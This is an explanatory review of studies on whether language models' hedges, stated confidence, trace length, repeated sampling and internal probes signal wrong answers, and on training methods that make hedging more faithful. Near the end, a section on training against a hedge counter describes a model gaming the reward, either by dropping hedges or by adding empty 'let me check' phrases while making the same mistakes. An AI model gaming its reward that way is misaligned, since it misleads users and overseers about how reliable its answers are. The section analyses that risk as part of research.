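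Many of these conflicts are between passages that are far apart, so a check of neighbouring sentences would miss them. When a story contradicted itself about geography, the distance between the two passages averaged 31% of its length, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. For switches in the narrator's point of view, the distance was much shorter, at about 5% of the story's length.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the errors coincide with the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy, or spread, of its next-token probabilities. In two Qwen3 models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. They conclude that models tend to make these errors when they are less certain. But passages with errors probably contain more names, dates and numbers than average, where a model may have more options to choose from even when it gets them right. Comparing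 passages with errors to error-free passages of the same kind would be a better test.

These rates can't be applied to factual writing, because a model writing a novel has to keep track of facts it invented, while a model writing a biography draws on facts it may have learned in training.

### How reliably detectors find them

The counts in *Lost in Stories* also depend on how many errors the checker missed. To measure this, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error.

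These figures can't be used to correct the table, because the rate of false alarms in the test doesn't carry over to other stories. A precision of 88% implies about 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, but the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story in total for GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been real mistakes that the Qwen model made by accident, which the test would have counted as false alarms. So it is hard to tell what share of the errors reported for GPT-5 were real.

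Two professional web novelists found only 17% of the planted errors, far fewer than the checker found. But they read 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story, and careful readers with more time would probably have found more.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer detectors on 1,646 texts, 538 of which contained a contradiction. Some were news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories into which other researchers had inserted a contradiction. The rest were step-by-step solutions that people had checked for conflicts between steps. Five of the detectors were decision models, which return a verdict with a probability instead of writing text, and the sixth was the language model gpt-6-sol.

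They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of contradictory texts that a detector flags with the share of consistent texts that it passes. For a yes/no verdict this equals the AUROC, so guessing scores 50%. Here it measures how well the detector finds contradictions, not how well contradictions indicate wrong answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 77.1% |
| pplx | 73.3% |
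| jev | 69.0% |
| gpt-6-luna | 67.0% |
| clef | 61.3% |
| d1 | 58.5% |

Even the best of these would give many false alarms where contradictions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 77% of contradictory texts and 23% of consistent ones, and 5 in every 100 texts contain a contradiction. It would flag about 4 of those 5 and about 22 of the other 95, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

Contradictions between reasoning steps may be especially hard to find. The decision model jev missed 49% of the contradictory documents and 81% of the contradictory solutions. The documents and solutions differ in other ways too, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any measure that uses an unchecked judge to find contradictions in reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried combining detectors by passing the cases where pplx was least certain to other decision models, but found no setting that improved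 on pplx alone.

### Contradictions in the input

A contradiction can also come from the user's input, for example when a client gives conflicting details about their finances. The model's answer may still happen to be right. But if the model doesn't mention the conflict, the user can't know that the answer depends on which statement was true.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models chains of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C", along with a premise that contradicted one of the links. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without reasoning training scored almost zero. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. Most models had no trouble with consistent chains of up to 128 steps.

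The models may have noticed the conflict and still scored low, because the prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an option without instructing them to choose it when premises conflict. "True" is also a defensible answer, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, came closer to separating what models can detect from what they report. They took American tax cases with known answers and added statements that contradicted a fact in the case. In one case, a married couple filed both separately and jointly. The models had to return the tax owed, or nothing if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate query, the same models had to label the facts as sufficient, incomplete or contradictory, without calculating anything.

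The table covers the four models that solved about 90% or more of the original cases.

| Model | Gave no answer to contradictory case | Gave the original answer | Found the contradiction when asked to check | Reported a contradiction in an original case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 75% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 15% | 63% | 75% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 76% | 80% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 68% | 83% | 4% |

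The models could evidently detect most of the contradictions, but the contradictions rarely affected their answers. The models may not have detected them while calculating, or may have detected them and used one of the two statements. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the answer format left no room for a comment and Sadowski and Chudziak didn't record the reasoning. The checking query made detection easier by listing contradiction as one of three possible labels.

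The four models were better at finding strict contradictions than looser conflicts. When asked to check, they found 95% to 97% of the conflicts between filing jointly and separately, but only 30% to 59% of those about the number of dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents weren't true contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent.

Having a model solve the case repeatedly was a much poorer test than asking it for a check. Three attempts by the same model disagreed on only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases, and also on 3% to 14% of the original ones. Most models ran with randomness turned off, so more varied sampling might have detected more of the contradictory cases.

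## Comparisons with length, difficulty, stated confidence and repeated sampling

Hard questions tend to make a model write more, hedge more and get more answers wrong. Because of this confounding by difficulty, hedges can be more common in wrong answers even if they carry no information about any particular answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 10 of the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones wrong. It hedges on 10 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, chosen at random within each group.

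| Questions | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Hard | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All | 31 of 60 (52%) | 39 of 140 (28%) |

The AUROC of hedging is 0.5 within each group, but 0.61 for all the questions together. Such a cue still has some use for someone with time to check only 60 of the 200 answers, who can check the hedged ones. But it wouldn't help someone who asks only hard questions, or who has to choose between two answers to the same question. Knowing which questions were hard would be a better guide than the hedges, with an AUROC of 0.77.

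Length causes a similar problem, since longer texts usually contain more hedges.

### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports both this comparison and a simpler one across all questions. The researchers collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight models answered text questions, and seven answered questions about images. GPT-4o labelled each response for nine behaviours, including any expression of doubt or confusion.

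Across all the text questions, responses that expressed doubt were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the others, a gap of 13.9 points. On image questions the gap was 16.1 points. Despite these gaps, doubt was a weak signal of error, because it appeared in only 30.8% of the wrong text responses and in 20.1% of the right ones. As a yes/no cue, it had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the result for ordinary answers in *Wrong with Confidence*.

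Combining different models can also make the link between expressed doubt and error look weaker. On image questions, the gap was 30.2 points among reasoning models and 24.8 points among instruct models, which have no special training in long reasoning, but 16.1 points when the two groups were combined. The reasoning models expressed doubt much more often and were also more accurate, so many of the doubtful responses came from the better models.

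For the same-question test, the researchers used two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and sampled eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems. They kept only the problems on which some responses expressed doubt and others didn't. For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of the responses without doubt from the accuracy of those with doubt, then averaged the differences. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

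| Behaviour | Thinking version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | +0.6 (−2.1 to +3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) |
| Self-correction | +26.7 (+20.3 to +33.4) | +7.8 (+3.5 to +12.1) |
| "Confidence calibration" | +30.5 (+25.4 to +36.3) | +51.8 (+45.3 to +58.2) |

Doubt was still a modest warning of error in the instruct version's attempts, but it did not help identify which of the thinking version's attempts were right. Two versions of the model that can read images showed no clear difference either (−1.7 and −0.4 points).

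Difficulty may not explain the whole drop from a gap of 14 points to almost none. The 14-point gap comes from eight models and three sets of questions, while the same-question test used one small model on mathematics. That test's averages also include problems on which all eight responses were right, where the difference is zero however much the model hedged. There were probably many such problems, since about 88% of the thinking version's responses were right. The gap could be larger on problems it only sometimes solved. But the same test did find large differences for other behaviours, so it was sensitive enough to detect some effects.

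When the model revised an earlier step, its response was right more often than its other responses to the same problem. A score that treated these corrected contradictions as signs of error would have ranked this model's revised responses lower, although they were more often right.

GPT-4o gave a response the "confidence calibration" label when the certainty in the response matched the strength of its reasoning. Across all the text questions, responses with this label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% of the others. Only 0.6% of wrong responses got the label. These differences are probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it was labelling, and it is hard to call a confident response well calibrated after seeing that it is wrong.

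The researchers reply that the label doesn't just reflect whether the answer was right, because it was also rare (3.4%) on lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. But GPT-4o also classified which answers were lucky guesses, again with access to the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't apply the label nearly as reliably.

Newer and larger models may hedge more usefully. The researchers also tested seven leading models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Responses that expressed doubt were right 51.5% of the time and the others 74.6%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. The test did not compare responses to the same question, so the gap could arise because models express doubt more often on harder questions, or because of differences between the models.

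Hedging might also cause some errors. When the researchers instructed the thinking version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. The instruction also changed other things about the reasoning, so the doubt itself may not have caused the drop.

### Length as a competing signal

If doubt in a reasoning trace mostly reflects long reasoning about a hard question, the length of the trace might be just as good a warning of error. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, using ten sets of questions and four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. On average, the AUROC of length was within 2 to 3 points (on a scale of 100) of that of stated confidence. Measuring length requires no special prompt,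 only access to the trace.

The two signals also complement each other. Devic and colleagues converted both to a common scale and added them, and the sum performed better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

They also searched the longer traces for "forking tokens", which are words or word parts that tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations. Several of these, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", also appear in lists of hedges. For OpenThinker2-32B, the number of forking tokens in a trace had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best-performing word for each question set gave 0.724, and that word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets.

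A count of one common hedge therefore did almost as well as length. But Devic and colleagues chose that hedge from 50 candidates because it worked best on the same answers, so the figure for a word chosen in advance would be lower. The count may also be little more than another measure of length. In two of the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with length, and combining the two raised AUROC only to 0.739. Devic and colleagues argue instead that length works because long traces contain many forks. The correlation is so close that it is hard to tell which interpretation is right.

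A test of whether length only reflects difficulty used 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among questions with the same rating, length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance. This is a weaker test than comparing attempts at the same question, because questions with the same rating still differ, and GPT-4o's ratings may not match how hard the questions are for OpenThinker2.

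Training could also link length to errors in reasoning models. A common method called GRPO divides the reward or penalty for each response by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could teach a model to write more when it is likely to be wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division isn't necessary for the effect. Length was a weak signal in both cases.

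All of their models came from the Qwen family, and length became less informative on questions that the models mostly got wrong.

### Apple's on-device model

Most of the evidence for length and hedge counts comes from models that write long reasoning traces. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested a very different model, Apple's model of about 3 billion parameters that app developers can run on Apple devices. They had also created the hedge-to-verify ratio (HVR), so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

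Researchers took 3,019 short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.548, and a more flexible classifier reached only 0.566. Stated confidence, the best of the features, would have had an AUROC of about 0.53 by itself.

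Pandey and colleagues describe the AUROC of 0.548 as statistically equivalent to chance, meaning that it was reliably below 0.60, the lowest value they considered useful. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so the features contained some information, but too little to be useful in practice. They also write that the errors of Apple's model were harder to detect than those of three similar models. In their results, this is true for two of the three, which had AUROCs of 0.591 and 0.641, but not for Gemma, which had 0.542.

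The answers had little room for hedges because they were short and had to fit a fixed structure. The selection also excluded answers with low stated confidence, but this probably removed few, because stated confidence averaged 98.8 whether or not the answer was right.

A second test used free-form answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). HVR had an AUROC of 0.543 on trivia, indistinguishable from chance, and 0.590 on mathematics. Length did no better on trivia (0.513) but reached 0.680 on mathematics, where the answers include the working.

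Pandey and colleagues then removed the part of HVR that length could predict. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.449 on trivia and 0.502 on mathematics, so HVR added nothing beyond length. In their earlier tests on reasoning models, HVR had done better than length on average. The results probably differ because a model that writes little reasoning has few chances to hedge or check its work.

Agreement among five samples was much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematics. The researchers also tried withholding answers when the samples disagreed too much. Without this filter, the model got about 44 of 103 factual questions right and 59 wrong. With it, the model answered 29 questions, 24 of them correctly. The filter withheld 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also about 20 of the 44 right ones.

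### The strongest case for hedging

The best results for hedging come from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In a single prompt, they asked the model for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer and a percentage confidence, and told it to hedge if it was uncertain. They then removed the percentage and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how confident the rest of the response sounded. Averaged over all the models, this rating's AUROC was about 10% higher than that of the next-best method.

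The advantage was mostly in the weaker models, as these examples show:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of rated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 mini | 83% | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | 0.776 | 0.741 |

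Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how sure they were. Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so for small models the rating partly detected failures to follow instructions rather than doubt. For the stronger models, the rating did about as well as the stated percentage.

That is still far better than the figure of about 0.56 that other researchers found for hedges in ordinary answers. One reason may be that Llama 4 Maverick read the whole analysis and could find gaps or mistakes as well as hedges. It also saw the question and could answer 79% of these questions correctly itself, so its own knowledge may have affected its ratings.

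Tao and colleagues tested whether the judge interpreted hedges correctly, but they used statements it could not verify, such as whether someone's classmate owned a guitar. The judge ranked phrases like "highly likely" and "doubtful" sensibly, but its ratings of responses to academic questions could still have reflected its knowledge of the subject. Rating the responses again with the hedges removed would show how much of the AUROC came from hedging.

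They also compared these methods with repeated sampling on the Qwen3 models. The last column is the AUROC of agreement between the original answer and ten more samples.

| Model | Stated confidence | Rated wording | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

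For the largest model, sampling improved AUROC by 0.11 over rated wording, though Tao and colleagues call the improvement from sampling relatively marginal. Sampling became more informative as the models got larger, while rated wording became less so. The smallest model got only a quarter of the questions right, so it seems unlikely that it was the best at expressing uncertainty. The high AUROC of rated wording for that model makes more sense if the judge was picking up broken responses.

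### Text compared with internal states

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing, may contain information about errors that is missing from the text. Researchers test for this with probes, small classifiers trained on the activations. If probes detected errors much better than text cues did, the text would lack a lot of useful information.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a text classifier with a hidden-state probe on hard mathematics problems in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They sampled 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The text classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of the sentences. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and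 0.77 for the larger one, while the probe's was 0.81 for both.

The researchers decided in advance that a probe would have to beat the text features by at least 0.05 to count as evidence that it was using extra information from the activations, and the probe didn't. Adding its score to the text features did improve the predictions, so the activations probably contain a little information that the text features miss. But the examples the researchers give of text features describe the structure of a trace rather than its hedges, so the good result for text isn't evidence that hedging in particular signals error.

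Difficulty and length affect probes too. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for five variables, including trace length, problem difficulty and the form of the answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

They also examined which errors the probe missed by restarting wrong traces from many intermediate points and checking whether the model could still reach the right answer. In the larger model, the probe rated as probably right 47% of the wrong traces where the model could still recover from every point they tried, and 81% of those where some step had left it almost no chance of recovering. The probe was therefore better at catching errors that another attempt might have fixed anyway.

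A model's activations can also reveal an error when its text contains no hedges. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems in several steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes detected whether a context contained a planted error with AUROCs of about 0.99. Yet the four instruct models didn't hedge once in 258 responses each, so no method of counting or weighing hedges could have found those errors. A reasoning version of one of them hedged in only 1% to 2% of its responses.

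But the probes couldn't predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53). This result is less certain than the one for detection because it counts only problems that a model solved without a planted error, and the reported percentages imply at most about 27 of these per model.

Token probabilities are another internal measure, and some services provide them. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used them to track how uncertainty changes over a trace. They summarized each trace with features such as its average uncertainty near the start, middle and end, and how steeply uncertainty fell. Some of the features also required access to the model's parameters. A simple classifier trained on these features had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.81 on school mathematics for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion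 parameters, and from 0.52 to 0.80 on a set of logic puzzles.

Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces with right answers than in traces with wrong ones. A total count of hedges does not capture how uncertainty changes over a trace. For one model, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.80, though many solutions to school mathematics problems may not be much longer than that.

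### Costs and scores

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods based on wording as simple and computationally light. A word list fits that description, but a judge model requires another call for every answer. The table groups signals by model and questions, and lists what each signal requires beyond writing the original answer.

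| Models and questions | Signal | Extra cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models, text questions | Any expressed doubt | One call to a judge model | 0.55 |
| Seven leading models, graduate-level science | Any expressed doubt | One call to a judge model | 0.62 |
| Apple's on-device model, trivia / school mathematics | Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| | HVR | Counting phrases | 0.54 / 0.59 |
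| | HVR and stated confidence | Counting phrases and a few tokens | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| | Length | None | 0.51 / 0.68 |
| | Agreement among five samples | Five samples | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| OpenThinker2-32B, average of ten question sets | Trace length | None | 0.73 |
| | Best single word, chosen afterwards | Counting a word | 0.72 |
| | Token probabilities | Access to probabilities | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B, academic subjects | Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.69 |
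| | Rated wording | One call to a judge model | 0.71 |
| | Agreement with ten samples | Ten samples | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B, hard mathematics | Eleven text features | Training on marked answers | 0.77 |
| | Probe | Training on marked answers and access to activations | 0.81 |

Figures are comparable only when they come from the same models and questions. On TriviaQA, for example, counting "maybe" had an AUROC of 0.81 for OpenThinker2-32B, while agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.75 for Apple's model. This doesn't show that counting one word works better than sampling five answers, because no one tested the two methods on the same model with TriviaQA. OpenThinker2-32B is also about ten times as large as Apple's model and writes long reasoning traces. On Apple's model, the score based on counting hedges barely beat chance on the same kind of questions.

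Any signal that partly reflects difficulty will look better at predicting errors on a test that mixes easy and hard questions than on one where the questions are about equally hard.

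## Attempts to make hedging more informative

Models hedge too rarely and too loosely for their hedges to reveal many errors. Repeated sampling reveals more, but ordinary users never see the samples. A developer could use repeated sampling to measure a model's confidence, then choose a hedge to match. That hedge would be at most as reliable as the measurement, but it could still be a better warning than the model's usual hedges.

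### Training a model on hedged versions of its own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It builds training examples from the model's own answers, so it needs a set of questions but no answer key:

1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. Split each answer into claims. (The researchers skipped this step in their experiments, because nearly all the answers made a single claim.)
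3. Calculate the confidence in each claim as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
4. Look up that number in a table of hedges and add the matching hedge to the claim.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the new answers. Suppose seven of ten samples name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three each name someone different. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and its hedge is "likely". The other three agree with none and get "impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each name about as often as before, but with a hedge attached. After training, the model can add these hedges without generating extra samples.

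The table shows results for OLMo2 13B, an open model that Eikema and colleagues trained on questions from PopQA. The cMFG columns show how well the model's wording matched its intrinsic confidence.

| Questions | cMFG, original | cMFG, prompted to hedge | cMFG, after FUT | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after FUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
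| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

The trained model's hedges seem to track its confidence. It used the whole range of hedges and scored 0.78, whereas the same mix of hedges assigned at random would have scored only about 0.63. The 0.78 isn't impressive by itself, because a model that attached the same moderate hedge to everything could score 0.75.

The loss of accuracy is larger when the trained model is compared with the original model prompted to hedge. Prompting alone raised accuracy to 48.0% on Natural Questions and 69.2% on TriviaQA. The grading was also lenient because it counted any answer containing the correct name as right, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would pass if he did direct it. The trained model used "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA answers. A reader would take such an answer as a denial, but the model may have used the word only because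 it didn't repeat the name in other samples.

Generating the training data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours per model on one Nvidia H100 processor. Measuring the result cost about $25 for each combination of model and question set, because it used GPT-5 as the judge.

Eikema and colleagues compared the hedges with the model's other samples, not with the truth. They acknowledge that a model can still be confidently wrong after FUT.

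### Faithful wording on other tasks

Liu and colleagues retested FUT on ten sets of questions and compared it with their own approach. They first used reinforcement learning to teach a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward was higher when the score matched the agreement among samples, and it also depended on whether the answer was right. Their full method, RLMF, added metacognitive feedback. The model predicted how faithful its own scores were, and training gave extra weight to faithful responses when the prediction was accurate. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaced the scores with hedges.

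The table gives averages over the ten sets. For the last two methods, these are the results before the rewriting step. It uses cMFG\*, the revised score, so the values aren't comparable with those in the previous table. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

| Model | Training | cMFG\* | Accuracy | Brier score |
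|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | FUT | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

FUT made both models more faithful, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 17 points and its Brier score got worse. Liu and colleagues write that FUT works mainly on questions like those in its training data. Their results for Qwen don't fit this claim well, since its faithfulness on PopQA, the training task, rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. About half of its average gain came from one set, where the score rose from 0.07 to 0.71.

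RLMF generalized much better to new tasks. Both models trained only on PopQA questions but scored above 0.80 on all ten sets. Rewriting their confidence scores as hedges barely changed the averages (0.82 and 0.83).

Faithfulness and the ability to predict errors didn't always improve together, though. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a better Brier score than RLMF but less faithful confidence scores. RLMF's score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.24 Llama would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 41%, its average accuracy. Liu and colleagues say their Brier score compares accuracy with intrinsic confidence, so it doesn't directly assess the hedges a reader would see.

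### Rewriting answers to match measured accuracy

FUT assigns one phrase to each range of confidence, but readers don't agree on what a phrase means. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence a phrase could convey, the average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* represents the confidence that a phrase conveys as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The mean is the average confidence readers infer from the phrase, and the concentration is higher when readers agree more. The method rewrites the model's answers without changing the model.

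In the most successful version, the model answers a question 20 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. If 16 answers fall into the largest group, the program takes an answer from that group and gives it a distribution with a mean of 0.8. It then corrects the mean with a formula known as Platt scaling:

μ′ = σ(w · log(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the program chooses w and b to fit answers already marked right or wrong. If w is 1 and b is −1, a mean of 0.8 becomes about 0.6. The program finds the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

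This method is fitted to answers marked right or wrong, so it targets whether an answer is correct instead of how confident the model is. The researchers tested it on five models and three sets of questions, using 30% of each set to fit the correction. The table shows how much the rewriting reduced calibration error on the remaining questions.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
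|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The correction carried over to new sets, but these figures don't show that the hedges became better at identifying errors. If w is positive, Platt scaling never changes the order of the answers, so the corrected number has exactly the same AUROC as the original one. Calibration error would fall even if the method simply made every overconfident answer sound less sure. The new wording may still separate right from wrong answers better than the old wording did, since it draws on 20 samples, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. (It does report large gains in what it calls "faithfulness", but that measures how much the truth would surprise a reader, and lowering confidence across the board could improve it too.)

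The researchers used three small language models in place of human readers, both to rate phrases when building the list and to rate the rewritten answers. The method may therefore have chosen phrases that suit these models better than they suit people. Generating the samples also takes a lot of computation. Starting from how confident the original answer sounds could avoid most of the samples, but this reduced calibration error by only 38% to 43% when the correction came from the same set.

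### Marking doubtful steps

A warning at the end of an answer comes too late to prevent a mistake. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write `<uncertain>` whenever its reasoning became unreliable. Another program could then look up the missing fact before the model gave its answer.

In training, a right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and got 0 with one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is 5p − 2(1 − p) without the marker and 3.5p with it. Adding the marker therefore raises the average score when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

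The training questions resembled those in TriviaQA. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often answers to five sets of questions contained the marker before and after training. The model had the same instruction to use the marker both times.

| Questions | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 47% → 72% | 4% → 23% | 0.71 → 0.75 |
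| 2WikiMultihopQA | 49% → 74% | 0% → 17% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 46% → 82% | 4% → 42% | 0.71 → 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 29% → 67% | 3% → 42% | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| MuSiQue | 52% → 95% | 0% → 85% | 0.76 → 0.55 |

Training made the model flag far more of its errors, but also far more of its right answers. AUROC improved slightly on two datasets, barely changed on two others and fell almost to chance on MuSiQue, where the model flagged nearly everything. More flags can still be useful if missing an error is much worse than checking an answer unnecessarily. Guo and colleagues say the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, but those figures are shares of all answers.

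They also report that average accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of this gain could come from better formatting. Before training, only 59% of responses contained the final answer line that the grader looked for, and afterwards almost all did. Among responses with that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model to end with a stated confidence p instead. A right answer earned 2p − p² points and a wrong one −p². If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 with no loss of accuracy. When a program used either the stated confidence or the marker to decide when to look up facts, the stated confidence led to slightly more right answers (41.6% against 40.9%) with fewer lookups (48% of questions against 61%). All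 of these tests used factual questions, so it is unclear whether either signal would work for writing code or for longer tasks.

### Training against a hedge counter

None of these studies trained a model directly to score well on a hedge counter, so the effects of doing so are mostly a matter of argument. If training rewarded every hedge, the model could most easily score well by hedging everything, and its hedges would carry no information. If training rewarded a low hedge count or a low hedge-to-verify ratio, the model could drop its hedges or add empty checks while making the same mistakes, as Pandey and colleagues warn. If it dropped every hedge, the accuracy of unhedged traces would fall from the 96% they found to about 80%, the accuracy of all the answers. In a trace with six hedges and two checks, adding four empty repetitions of "let me check" would lower the ratio from 2 to 0.86.

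A reward that also depends on whether the answer is right should be harder to exploit, because unnecessary hedges reduce the reward. Even so, Guo and colleagues added a penalty for using the marker more than twice in a response. They report that some weaker or more format-oriented rewards led the model to overuse the marker or failed to produce a useful signal, but give no figures for those failures.

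An earlier version of the reward favored using the marker only when p was below 20%. The final version raised the share of errors flagged on held-out questions from 61% to 76%, but AUROC fell from about 0.72 to 0.70 because the model also flagged more right answers. Comparing the two versions only by the share of errors flagged would therefore favor the one that separates right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

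Liu and colleagues trained their model on numbers and added the words later for a related reason. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, and measures of faithfulness don't penalize a model for repeating the same hedge.

### How readers respond to imperfect hedges

A hedge prevents mistakes only if people act on it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model must pick it from 24 similar ones. They showed 210 people recorded turns by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

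Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column shows an estimate of how often participants chose correctly, either by accepting a right move or by not accepting a wrong one.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With a description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
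| With a description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

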